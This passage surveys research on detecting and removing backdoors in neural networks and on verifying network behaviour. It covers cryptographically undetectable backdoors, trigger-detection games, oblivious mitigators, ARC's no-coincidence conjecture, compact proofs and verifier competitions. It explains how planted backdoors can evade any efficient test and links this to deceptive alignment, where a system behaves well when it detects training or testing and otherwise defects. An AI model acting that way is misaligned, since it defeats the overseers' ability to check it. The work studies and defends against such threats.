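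Kaneko also concludes that a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct any trigger condition installed in this way. This is of limited help in reading the network, because the reconstruction is itself a trained network, and a defender who can recognise the bad output could already test any given input by running the original network. Collecting representative examples of triggers may also be the hardest part of the defender's task.

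### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a network can plant a backdoor in it so that no efficient algorithm can distinguish it from an honestly trained network. The work focuses on relatively simple models (Quanta Magazine, 2023).

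Wurm stresses that neither this theorem nor the Σ₂ᵖ-completeness of worst-case trigger detection implies the other. If someone broke the ciphers behind the cryptographic theorem, its backdoors might become easy to find, but the completeness result would still hold. The two results also concern different tasks. Wurm's analyst looks for a single patch that works on every input. The cryptographic detector only has to guess whether a network has a backdoor, and the trigger may be a small change that differs from input to input.

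### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A bank that can't tell whether its network has a backdoor might still be able to detect when a particular application triggers one. Christiano and colleagues define this task as a game over a known class of functions with yes/no outputs, such as all networks of a certain size.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from the class.
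2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the class. It must disagree with f at x*, and may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender gets f with a fresh random input or f* with x*. The defender sees the function's full description, can draw further inputs from the distribution, and has to say which of the two pairs it is.

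The class is *ε-defendable* with confidence 1 − δ if the defender has a strategy that wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, including one who knows the strategy.

The order of the steps matters. In the class of functions that refuse exactly one applicant and approve everyone else, an attacker who knew x* from the start could choose an f that refuses only x* and an f* that refuses only some other random applicant. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a function that refuses one random applicant, along with an unrelated applicant whom it approves, and could do no better than guess.

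With unlimited computing time, the defender's lowest possible failure rate is within a constant factor of d·ε, capped at ½. The number d is the *VC dimension* of the class, the largest number of inputs to which its functions can give every possible combination of answers. For rules that approve everyone above some income, d is 1, because no such rule approves the poorer of two applicants and refuses the richer.

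The defender draws a batch of about 1/(5ε) inputs, labels them with the function received, and uses them to predict the answer for the input in question. The defender repeats this many times with fresh inputs and raises the alarm if most predictions contradict the function's own answer. For ε of one in a million, each batch has about 200,000 inputs, and at least 80% of batches contain none on which f and f* disagree, so most predictions reflect the honest function. If d is 1,000, the proof bounds the failure rate at about 1.5%.

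When ε reaches about 1/d, this defence can become impossible. The attacker can use d inputs on which the class allows every combination of answers and change the answer on just one of them, so the altered function is as plausible as the original.

The learning method behind this bound takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues therefore call a class *efficiently defendable* if a defender can reach any confidence 1 − δ in time polynomial in the input length n and 1/δ, as long as ε is smaller than some inverse polynomial in n and 1/δ.

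Every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable. Learnable here means *PAC* (probably approximately correct) learnable, which requires a polynomial-time algorithm that uses random labelled examples to produce a predictor that is very likely to be right on almost all inputs. The algorithm must work for any input distribution and any labelling function in the class. The defender uses the same vote as before, with this algorithm making the predictions.

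A class can be efficiently defendable without being efficiently learnable, at least if programs may consult a shared table of random values. A class of 2ⁿ random functions is infeasible to learn, but any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the class contains no f* close enough to f for the attacker to use. This example is artificial, and Christiano and colleagues had no natural one.

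If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, the class of all polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable. The proof uses a pseudorandom function, a program that maps each input to a bit that looks random to anyone without its secret key. The honest function f is an obfuscated version of this program. After x* is chosen at random, the attacker prepares a *punctured* key, which gives the correct bit for every input except x* and reveals no usable information about the bit at x*. The backdoored function f* is an obfuscated program that contains the punctured key and the wrong bit for x*.

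A third program, with the punctured key and the *right* bit for x*, shows why the defender can't notice. It computes the same function as f, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. Replacing the right bit with the wrong one gives f*, and nobody who has only the punctured key can tell which bit is right. So no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than random guessing, even with both the trigger and the full program. Since ReLU networks can simulate circuits, the same is true of polynomial-size networks.

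A defender who also had the original key could compute the correct bit. Christiano and colleagues suggest that knowing how a network was produced, including its training data, might similarly make detection feasible when the weights alone are not enough.

Decision trees have a defence that needs no learning. A decision tree asks yes/no questions about one input value at a time until it reaches a leaf, the endpoint that gives the answer. If all combinations of values are equally likely, a random input reaches any given leaf that is 30 questions deep with probability 2⁻³⁰. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in a million therefore needs 30 or more questions.

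Suppose f and f* are two such trees that disagree on at most one input in 2⁶⁰. They disagree on every input that follows the same paths as x* through both trees. If x* needed fewer than 30 questions in each tree, they would disagree on more than one input in 2⁶⁰, so at least one of the paths must have 30 questions or more. That path is very unlikely to be the one in f, because the attacker chose f before x* was drawn at random. The defender can therefore run the tree once on each input and flag any input that needs 30 questions or more.

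Christiano and colleagues call such a defence *mechanistic* because it uses the way the function computes its answer. Interpretability researchers hope to do something similar with networks, but an example by Thomas Read suggests that it won't always be simple. He found a logical formula that differs from "xₙ₋₁ and xₙ" on only one of its 2ⁿ inputs, the trigger. On random inputs, every gate receives each combination of values at least an eighth of the time. A monitor that checks single gates for unusual activity would therefore miss the trigger, although rewriting the formula in a simpler form exposes it.

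The motivation for this work is an analogy with *deceptive alignment*, the possibility that an AI system cooperates when it detects cues that it is in training and behaves uncooperatively otherwise. Nobody draws the trigger at random in that case, so the theorems don't apply directly. Christiano and colleagues also doubt that learning-based defences would be satisfactory there, because a similar learning process would have produced the deceptive system.

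### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares defences that remove backdoors without looking for them to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program adds and subtracts modulo 100 but gives wrong results on a random 15% of inputs. To find 37 + 45, we can pick a random number, say 20, and use the program to compute 37 + 20, 45 − 20, and then the sum of the two results. All three steps are right about 61% of the time, so the most common result over many random choices is almost certainly 82. The method works even if the program always gets 37 + 45 wrong, and it doesn't reveal whether the program does.

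For machine learning, Goldwasser and colleagues call the defender's procedure a *mitigator*. It may run the suspect model on inputs of its choice and, in some versions, use fresh labelled examples. Its output must be accurate on average and close to a standard that depends only on the data distribution, so that it is nearly the same whichever sufficiently accurate model the supplier provides. The procedure must also take less computation than training a new model, since otherwise the defender could train one instead.

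One mitigator handles yes/no inputs, written as 1 and −1, when all combinations are equally likely. It requires the correct labels to be close to a weighted sum of parities in which every nonzero weight is at least some threshold τ in size. For τ = 0.3, the suspect model's average squared error must be at most 0.0025, so the supplier can shift each weight by at most 0.1. Parities that belong in the function then have weights of at least 0.2 in size in the suspect model, and all others have at most 0.1. An efficient algorithm finds the parities with large weights by querying the model. The defender keeps only this list of parities, which the supplier could not alter, and estimates their true weights from fresh examples.

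For functions of 1,024 inputs built from parities over at most ten of them, the mitigator takes polynomial time, while a standard method for learning from random examples alone takes on the order of 1,024¹⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰. But τ may be as small as 1/512 for such functions, and the theorem then applies only if the suspect model errs on no more than about one input in 38 million.

Another mitigator corrects one answer at a time and works when the labels are close to a linear function. Suppose the true function is 3x + 1 and an attacker has changed the model's answer at x = 5. The defender reads the model's answers at two random points, say 7 at x = 2 and 10 at x = 3, and extends the line through them to get 16 at x = 5. Repeating this with other points and taking the median protects against the few answers that the attacker has also changed. When the function has many input variables,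 the defender picks two random points that lie on a line with the point being corrected. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of variables n, and the method needs no labelled examples.

This method also requires the suspect model to be much more accurate than the answer it guarantees. In high dimensions, two random points tend to be close together and far from the input, so extending the line magnifies errors roughly n times. To guarantee an answer within 1 unit when n = 100, the theorem requires nearly all of the suspect model's answers to be within 0.0005. A version for polynomials of degree d uses d + 1 points on a line and magnifies errors by up to (nd²)ᵈ, ignoring constants. For n = 100 and d = 3, that is about 730 million.

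Querying points close to the input would magnify errors less, but an attacker can corrupt every point near one input without noticeably lowering the model's overall accuracy. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* had already described a way to "immunize" a network at run time, but according to Christiano and colleagues it works only for models that satisfy a smoothness condition.

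The guarantees make quite different demands on the data:

| What the defender can do | Distribution of inputs | Functions or labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise a trigger by learning | Any, if the trigger is a random draw from it | Both functions belong to an efficiently learnable class |
| Recognise a trigger in a decision tree | All yes/no combinations equally likely | Both functions are trees of polynomial size |
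| Build a clean model | All yes/no combinations equally likely | Correct labels close to a function without small nonzero parity weights |
| Correct single answers | Uniform over a bounded convex region | Correct labels close to a linear or low-degree polynomial function |

In the game for recognising triggers, the attacker chooses the distribution and the trigger is drawn at random. In the removal game, the attacker may choose the trigger but can't control the distribution. A defender can check the suspect model's accuracy on random examples, but generally has to assume that the condition on the labels holds.

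Every method needs some such conditions. Goldwasser and colleagues derive this from a theorem Vitaly Feldman published in 2009. If the distribution can be anything, running a suspect model on chosen inputs gives essentially no advantage over learning from random examples.

These results show that, under the stated conditions, a mitigator can remove a backdoor's effects even when no efficient test could detect the backdoor. The defender never learns whether there was one. The methods change the model's answers but don't edit its weights, since one builds a new model and the other works around the old weights. They are also far from practical for language models, because random strings of tokens are almost never meaningful text and the assumption of uniform inputs therefore fails. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether broader conditions that real data commonly meet would be enough.

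## Explanations and proofs that make checking easier

Someone who knows more about a network, such as the developer who trained it, could explain why it never breaks a certain rule, so that an analyst only has to check the explanation. A short explanation that can be checked quickly is a certificate that the network obeys the rule. Verification is co-NP-complete, so if every rule that a network obeys had such a certificate, NP would equal co-NP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Some rules therefore probably have no such certificate, and even a developer with unlimited computing time couldn't provide one for them.

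Researchers therefore relax the requirements. Some accept a checker that is occasionally wrong, some accept a claim about the average input, and some let the checker question the developer instead of reading a finished proof.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of the expected 10%, there should be an explanation, though perhaps not a proof.

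The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a precise conjecture about *reversible* circuits, in which every gate, and therefore the whole circuit, gives different outputs for different inputs. Let C be a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. A *match* is an input that ends in n zeros and gives an output that also ends in n zeros. C has property P if it has no matches at all. According to the conjecture, there is a polynomial-time verifier V that reads C and an advice string π, such that:

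- for every C with property P, some advice string of polynomial length makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no such string exists.

The advice string serves as the explanation. For n = 20, a random circuit could have 400 layers of 20 gates, where each gate applies one of the 40,320 reversible operations on three bits.

Theorists conjecture that deep random circuits of this kind are hard to tell from random permutations, so we can estimate the number of matches as if the outputs were random. About a trillion inputs (2⁴⁰) end in 20 zeros, and each has about a one in a million (2⁻²⁰) chance of being a match, so a typical circuit should have about a million matches. The chance that it has none is roughly e^(−2²⁰), or 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰. There are fewer than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ circuits of this size, so we should not expect even one of them to have property P by chance.

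Some circuits have property P anyway. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has no matches, because it turns 20 zeros at the end of the input into 20 ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with property P has it because of some structure, and that a short string is always enough to identify that structure.

### Why the verifier may be wrong

Deciding whether a circuit has property P is co-NP-hard. Given a formula with n variables, we can build a reversible circuit on three blocks of n bits, x, y and z, that leaves its input unchanged if x satisfies the formula and otherwise flips every bit of z. If some x satisfies the formula, an input with that x and z all zeros comes out unchanged, so its output also ends in zeros. If no x does, every input ending in zeros gives an output ending in ones. The circuit therefore has property P exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

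The conjecture requires V to accept every circuit with property P, given the right advice, but V may also accept some circuits without the property, as long as these are rare among random circuits. A stricter verifier that accepted exactly the circuits with property P would give every unsatisfiable formula a short certificate, so NP would equal co-NP. In the discussion of the post, the centre's researchers say that they, too, believe NP ≠ co-NP.

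An example shows why the allowance matters. Suppose a circuit with n = 20 leaves its first 20 bits unchanged and scrambles the other 40 without any pattern. Only the scrambled bits affect whether an input is a match, which leaves about a million cases, each with a one-in-a-million chance of matching. We'd expect one match on average, and about 37% of such circuits have none, purely by chance. The advice can include the fact that the first 20 bits are unchanged, but there is no explanation for why some of these circuits have a match and others don't. V has to accept the circuits with no match, so it will presumably accept the others too and be wrong on about 63% of these circuits. These errors don't contradict the conjecture, because hardly any random circuits leave 20 bits unchanged.

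The conjecture concerns a claim about all inputs, but an accepted explanation doesn't prove that claim. In the bank example, an accepted explanation would mean that the network has the kind of structure that could make the rule hold for every applicant, but the network might still wrongly approve someone.

### Heuristic arguments

V would check heuristic arguments rather than proofs. Mathematicians often use such arguments, for example to estimate how many pairs of primes below a million differ by two. A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x, so if n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, there should be about 6,250 pairs. They are not quite independent, because if n is odd, n + 2 is also odd and therefore more likely to be prime. Correcting for divisibility by 2, 3, 5 and so on raises the estimate to about 8,250, close to the true number of 8,169.

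Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, ask whether an algorithm could reason in this way. Their *heuristic estimator* would give a best guess for a mathematical quantity based on a set of heuristic arguments, treating quantities as independent until an argument gave a reason not to. Their main open problem is whether any such estimator can use the arguments that mathematicians find valid without also accepting spurious ones.

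A heuristic argument, unlike a proof, can give a badly wrong estimate if it misses an important correlation. A detector might report a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 1 in 10¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes only a few million samples, while sampling the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs. But if the same inputs meet all three conditions, the true probability is one in a million, and the estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion.

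### Doubts about the conjecture

One of the centre's researchers acknowledges in the discussion of the post that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. A commenter points out that some short true statements have only astronomically long proofs. Hilton, who works at the centre, and his colleagues answer that an explanation need not be a proof. The commenter replies that any precise system of heuristic arguments will have its own blind spots, and that most mathematical facts have no explanation shorter than the computation that confirms them.

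Hilton accepts that many facts have no explanation but denies that they count as outrageous coincidences. Ten bits can specify about 1,000 statements, and if each has a 1% chance of being true, around ten will be true by luck. Property P is different because luck should produce no examples of it. This answers the point about arbitrary facts well but is weaker against the point about blind spots, since a circuit could have the property for a reason that no efficient verifier can recognise, even with advice.

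The conjecture would be hard to refute. If someone constructed an infinite family of circuits and proved that they all have property P, that proof could serve as the advice. Neyman notes that this argument rules out only explicit counterexamples. Someone might still show that every verifier misses some circuit, without being able to identify it. Proving the conjecture may be no easier. The centre suspects that, if true, it can't be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P by chance.

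There is little evidence so far. Neyman reports that when the centre sampled small circuits with property P, the structure responsible was immediately obvious, but this doesn't settle the question for large circuits. The centre had earlier tried a similar principle on counting triangles in random graphs and found it true for uninteresting reasons. *refuting NCP*, a set of personal notes, predicts that the principle will also hold for uninteresting reasons in many systems that compress well, and expresses doubt that it holds in general. The exact 99% figure may matter little, since *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* derives an arbitrarily stronger version from the original and one further assumption.

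### Finding an explanation that exists

Even if the conjecture is true, it implies only that an explanation exists, not that anyone can find it efficiently. Suppose someone obfuscates a circuit whose property has a simple explanation. The original circuit, its explanation and the random choices made during obfuscation would together be good advice, because a verifier could rerun the obfuscation and check that it produces the same obfuscated circuit. But an analyst who has only the obfuscated circuit has no efficient way to recover this advice.

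The Alignment Research Center's answer is to observe the network during training. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives obfuscation as the reason, since structure may be visible when training adds it to the weights but unrecoverable afterwards. In the "train and explain" version, a second algorithm would build the explanation alongside training and take at most a constant multiple of the training time. That overhead would be manageable, but nobody has such an algorithm. The centre's earlier *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* named this step as the most likely main technical risk, because the centre had no simple account of why it should be tractable.

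David Matolcsi, who worked at the centre until January 2025, describes further difficulties in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. He doubts, for example, that anyone can say what an explanation should be allowed to take as given. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did, and nothing inside the model explains this any further, so an explanation may need to take it as given. But then an explanation might also take "the model behaves well when asked to" as given, which would make it useless for detecting deception.

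His other worry is that the search could run out of computing time before it finds anything relevant to safety. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory that connects the two. A search that rewards deep explanations might use up its time trying to rediscover gravity, which the model itself never did.

A researcher at the centre replied in 2026 that the plan had changed. The centre now hopes to explain everything about a purely computational system, including, for example, how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning. It would take as given only facts about the outside world, which the model can learn only from data. The explanation would describe the structure of the whole network instead of answering one chosen question, so researchers would have less need to decide in advance what to explain. This makes the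 plan clearer and easier to test, but also more ambitious. *A Mike's-Eye View* acknowledges that the centre doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and turning it into advice.

### Competing with sampling

Since 2025 the Alignment Research Center has measured its progress against random sampling. Its *Competing with sampling* introduces the *matching sampling principle*, which concerns an estimator that receives a network, an explanation and a question about the network's average output. The explanation may be at most a constant multiple of the network's size. The estimator gets as much computing time as it would take to run the network on 1/ε² inputs, and its squared error must be no larger than that of sampling that many inputs. The error is averaged over randomly chosen questions, because otherwise the explanation could simply contain the answer.

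The estimator must also be *mechanistic*. The centre has no formal definition of this word, but it roughly means never assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network with 20 yes/no inputs outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested, and the only available explanation suggests an average of 0. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because it would count the 100 observed outputs and use the explanation's average of 0 for the rest. To reach 1, it would need an explanation of why the network always outputs 1. This makes sense for a network that might behave well only when someone is testing it, though it looks perverse for one that behaves the same whether or not it is tested.

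The clearest success concerns networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for estimating a network's average output over Gaussian inputs without running the network on any input. If a ReLU unit's weighted sum follows a standard Gaussian distribution, the unit's average output can be calculated without sampling, and is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. The next layer receives sums of many such outputs, which are only approximately Gaussian, so the method tracks the distribution's *cumulants* from layer to layer. These are the means and covariances, followed by numbers that measure how far the distribution is from Gaussian.

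For networks of width n and a typical error of ε, this takes time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions instead of ReLUs, and an error no larger than about 1/n. In experiments on ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they began to do worse than sampling at the most precise setting.

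The method did especially well on rare events. With a budget equal to about 5,700 samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than 1 in 5,700. The method's relative error stayed below 30% for events 100 times rarer than that. These results don't guarantee the method's accuracy on any particular network, because the errors are averages over random weights.

The method is ultimately meant for trained networks, but it has no good guarantees for them. When Wu and colleagues used it to train a small network to imitate a random one, it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. The centre has since opened a public contest on random networks with AIcrowd. The announcement describes the trained case as "remarkably hard".

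The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks, shows how hard this is. The most closely studied networks take a list of numbers and output the position of the second-largest.

| Numbers in the list | Parameters | Accuracy | State of understanding in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | All but 1 in 13,000 | Full |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less full |
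| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Partial, with no estimate that competes with sampling |

A hand-built version of the smallest network is fully understood, so a short argument can cover infinitely many inputs. After the network reads x₀ and x₁, its two hidden units hold ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). If the first is positive, x₁ is larger and the network reports the position of x₀, and if the second is positive, it reports the position of x₁. The trained network works in nearly the same way, but some coefficients that should be equal differ by about one part in 2,000. The researchers calculated the error rate of 1 in 13,000 from this difference. Confirming that rate by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

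The centre also counts how many surprising facts an explanation has to assume. For the ten-parameter network, the researchers had to check the signs and sizes of various weights and confirm that some coefficients were nearly equal, which came to about 40 bits. The centre counts an explanation as full if this total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training put into the weights. Checking every linear piece of a deep network would fail this test, since the number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth.

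In the 432-parameter network, *AlgZoo* identifies several units that track the largest number so far, with or without one of the recent inputs. Most of the other units have dense connections that nobody had worked out, and the approximation errors grew as the analysis went on. The network would fit on one printed page, so this is strong evidence that full explanations are hard to find with current methods, though it doesn't show that finding them is hard in the complexity-theoretic sense.

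### Compact proofs

A rigorous proof can also use an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation of how the network works, and returns a proven lower bound on the network's accuracy. A poor explanation makes this bound lower or the computation longer, but never makes the bound false.

Gross and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They studied transformers with a single attention layer and no perceptron layers, which read K numbers and output the largest. They compared 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. The strategies relied on different amounts of understanding of how the networks work.

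With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how it works. The shortest proof involves no runs and shows only that the accuracy is at least 0%. Understanding the network helps in finding proofs between these extremes. Suppose the network attends most to the largest number and copies whatever it attends to. The analyst can then check how much more strongly it attends to the larger of each pair of numbers, which takes about 2,000 comparisons, and whether it copies each of the 64 numbers correctly.

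A shorter proof usually gives a weaker bound. In this example, the preference might be too slight to guarantee the right answer when one of the numbers is exactly one below the largest. The proof must then count all such inputs as possible errors. The remaining inputs make up (63/64)⁴ of the total, so the proof guarantees an accuracy of 93.9%, even if the network is always right. Gross and colleagues found that the tightness of a bound can measure the quality of the explanation behind it, since an explanation that matches the network closely lets the proof count fewer inputs as possible errors.

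The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. An explanation describes the large-scale pattern in a weight matrix and leaves a remainder that looks like noise. Suppose 1,000 leftover terms each shift an output by up to 0.01. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and the total is around 0.3. A proof can't presume random signs, so it has to allow for all the terms pushing in the same direction, which gives a total of 10. This allowance grows as errors pass from one step of the computation to the next. To avoid this, Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with heuristic ones for typical cases, which would bring back the presumption of independence and its risks.

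They also barely shortened the part of the proof about how the network turns the number it attends to into an output. The proofs revealed nothing new about how the networks work. *Evaluating Explanations* mentions two later studies that use the method, by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). There seems to be no published compact proof for any network close to the size of a language model.

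Compact proofs verify an average over inputs, which random sampling can already estimate with little compute for a network of any size. A proof removes the small doubt that sampling leaves, but that alone would rarely justify the effort. Compact proofs are more useful for testing explanations, because a researcher who claims to understand a network can try to prove something with that understanding, and a weak bound will show how much the explanation is missing.

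### Proofs from someone with a reason to cheat

The developer of a neural network may not want others to understand it. A bank that bases its decisions on religion, for example, might give an auditor a harmless-sounding but false explanation. Complexity theorists have long studied proofs in which a powerful but untrusted prover, Merlin, tries to convince a checker, Arthur, who has much less computing power.

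Wäldchen and colleagues have adapted this idea to classifiers. Arthur is a classifier that sees only a few features of each input, and Merlin chooses which ones. Suppose Arthur has to tell which borrowers repaid their loans. He and Merlin could cheat by agreeing that Merlin will reveal "has a phone" for borrowers who repaid and "has an email address" for those who defaulted. Arthur would always be right, but the features themselves would give no information about repayment, because every borrower has both.

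A third player, Morgana, exposes the code by choosing features to make Arthur give the wrong answer. For example, if she reveals that a defaulter has a phone, Arthur takes him for a good borrower. Arthur may answer "don't know", so he can protect himself by accepting a feature as evidence for one class only if it is rare in the other. The system is *complete* if Arthur is usually right with Merlin's features and *sound* if Morgana rarely fools him. If both hold and the data meet certain conditions, Merlin's features must carry information about the class.

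One of these conditions excludes cases like the following. A dataset contains 1,000 good borrowers and 1,000 defaulters, and Arthur accepts any of 100 features as a sign of a good borrower. Each good borrower has exactly one of these features, and each feature belongs to ten good borrowers. Fifty of the defaulters have all 100. Merlin always succeeds and Morgana fools Arthur on only 5% of defaulters, yet someone with a given feature is more likely to be a defaulter, because 50 defaulters have it and only 10 good borrowers do. Wäldchen and colleagues call this imbalance *asymmetric feature correlation*.

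Finding small, informative features is hard in general. Unless P = NP, no efficient method for networks with d inputs can guarantee a set within a factor of, say, d⁰·⁹⁹ of the smallest, according to Wäldchen's *Interactive Classification 5*. Taking all d inputs already achieves a factor of d. The Merlin–Arthur approach leaves this problem unsolved and uses trained networks or other heuristics as the players. It measures completeness and soundness afterwards, just as developers train a classifier without guarantees and then measure its accuracy on test data.

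The auditor therefore verifies only an average over inputs, and only against the Morgana that the auditor could build. Wäldchen concludes that the auditor needs computing resources comparable to the firm's. A weak Morgana could miss a code that a stronger one would find. However, the auditor doesn't need a model of which inputs are realistic, and such a model may be harder to get than a good search method.

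Other work aims to verify a single answer. In 2024, Noga Amit and colleagues proposed training a model to prove each of its answers to a simple checking program. One of their tasks was finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 1,071 and 462, the answer is 21, and the proof is the equation

21 = 7 · 462 − 3 · 1,071.

The checker confirms that 21 divides both numbers and that the equation is right. Any common divisor of the two numbers must also divide the right-hand side, so none can be larger than 21. A wrong answer can't pass this check on any input, whatever the model's weights are. Training affects only how often, on average over inputs, the model gives both a correct answer and a valid proof.

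A program that checks a proof of each answer doesn't need to look inside the network that produced the answer. But this works only for tasks in which a correct answer has a proof that a program can check. Arithmetic and much of programming may qualify, but nobody knows what a proof would look like for a prediction such as "this applicant will repay the loan".

A prover can also convince a checker of a claim about all inputs, if the checker may ask questions. Around 1990, Carsten Lund and colleagues discovered a protocol for proving how many settings satisfy a logical formula. The earlier example, (a or b or c) and (a or b or not-c), has six. The checker first writes the formula as a polynomial that is 1 for satisfying settings and 0 for the others:

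g(a, b, c) = [1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)] · [1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)c].

The prover claims that the values of g over all eight settings add up to 6. They then go through the variables one at a time:

1. The prover adds up g over all settings of b and c and sends the result, 2 + 2a. At a = 0 and a = 1 this gives 2 and 4, which add up to 6 as claimed. The checker picks a random value for a, say 7, where the expression equals 16.
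2. The prover adds up g(7, b, c) over both settings of c and sends 14 − 12b. At 0 and 1 this gives 14 and 2, which add up to 16. The checker picks b = 3, which gives −22.
3. The prover sends g(7, 3, c) = (12c − 11)(1 − 12c). At 0 and 1 this gives −11 both times, which adds up to −22. The checker picks c = 2, which gives −299, and confirms it by computing g(7, 3, 2) directly.

A prover who claimed that there were only five satisfying settings would have to send a false expression in the first step. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so when the checker picks a random value, the prover is almost certainly left with another false claim to defend in the next step. In the last step the checker does the computation itself and finds the error. The checker picks its random values from a large range, usually the integers modulo a large prime, so that its chance of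 being fooled is tiny.

The same protocol can prove that a formula has no satisfying setting. An efficient program can translate the bank's verifying question into one about such a formula, so a developer could in principle convince the bank that its network never breaks the rule. The proof is a conversation with random questions rather than a fixed text, and the bank accepts a tiny risk of error, so this doesn't imply that NP equals co-NP. The protocol saves computing time only for the bank. In its direct form, it requires the developer to add up the polynomial over all settings of the remaining variables, and with 100 yes/no inputs the first sum has more than 10²⁹ terms.

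## What verification tools achieve on trained networks

Verifying a ReLU network is co-NP-complete, but a program can still be fast on many trained networks. Since 2017, researchers have built verifiers that settle many questions about small trained networks within minutes. Recently they have also used these verifiers to check circuits and sparse autoencoders.

### How a complete verifier works

A sound verifier never certifies a false claim, and a complete one always reaches a decision if it has enough time. The leading tools use *branch and bound*, which a small network can illustrate. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and computes

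f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Suppose someone claims that f never exceeds 2.5. A verifier could proceed as follows:

1. *Look for a counterexample.* The verifier tries some inputs, often following the gradient towards higher outputs. One input with f above 2.5 would refute the claim. Here there is none.
2. *Bound the units.* Each weighted sum lies between −2 and 2, so each unit outputs at most 2 and f is at most 4. This bound is loose because the two units reach 2 at different inputs.
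3. *Tighten the bounds.* For z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) never exceeds (z + 2)/2, the straight line joining its values at the two ends. Adding this line for both units gives x₁ + 2, so f is at most 3.
4. *Branch.* The verifier splits the problem by whether the first unit is on. If it is off, only the second unit contributes, so f is at most 2. The verifier discards, or *prunes*, this case. If the first unit is on, the bound becomes 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which still reaches 3.
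5. *Branch again.* The verifier splits the remaining case by the second unit. If both units are on, f equals 2x₁. If only the first is on, f equals x₁ + x₂. Neither can exceed 2, so the claim is true.

The verifier examined three cases instead of all four on/off patterns. In a larger network, one good bound can eliminate millions of patterns at once, and the verifier never needs to split units that stay on or off throughout the input region.

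α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2025, computes such linear bounds on a graphics processor. One of its newer components, which Zhou, Chavez and colleagues describe in *Clip-and-Verify*, uses linear constraints to cut away parts of the input region. In the example, assuming that the first unit is off means that x₁ + x₂ is at most 0, which removes half of the square of possible inputs.

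When the bounds stay too loose to prune any cases, every split doubles the number of open cases, so 40 splits leave about a trillion. Bounds tend to get looser with depth, because each layer's bounds depend on those of the layer before. A larger input region also leaves more units unstable, so more of them need to be split. If a network has only a few inputs, a verifier can instead divide the input region into smaller boxes. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 boxes, but doing the same for 3,072 inputs gives 2³⁰⁷².

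Two networks that compute the same function can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. For example, a unit whose weighted sum z always lies between 1 and 3 is always on and outputs z. We can replace it with 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z), which also equals z but uses two unstable units, meaning units that are on for some inputs and off for others. A program called Relusplitter destabilises units in this general way to create harder test problems.

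### Results of the verification competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition has run every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the most recent edition. The figures below come from the previous year's report, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), so current tools may do better.

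Seven tools competed. Each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit, and the tool had to prove the property or produce a counterexample. The people who proposed a benchmark set its time limits, which could total at most six hours. Tools had 20 seconds per problem for some small text classifiers, 100 seconds for the CIFAR-100 image classifiers and 116 seconds for networks that warn aircraft of collisions. They earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one.

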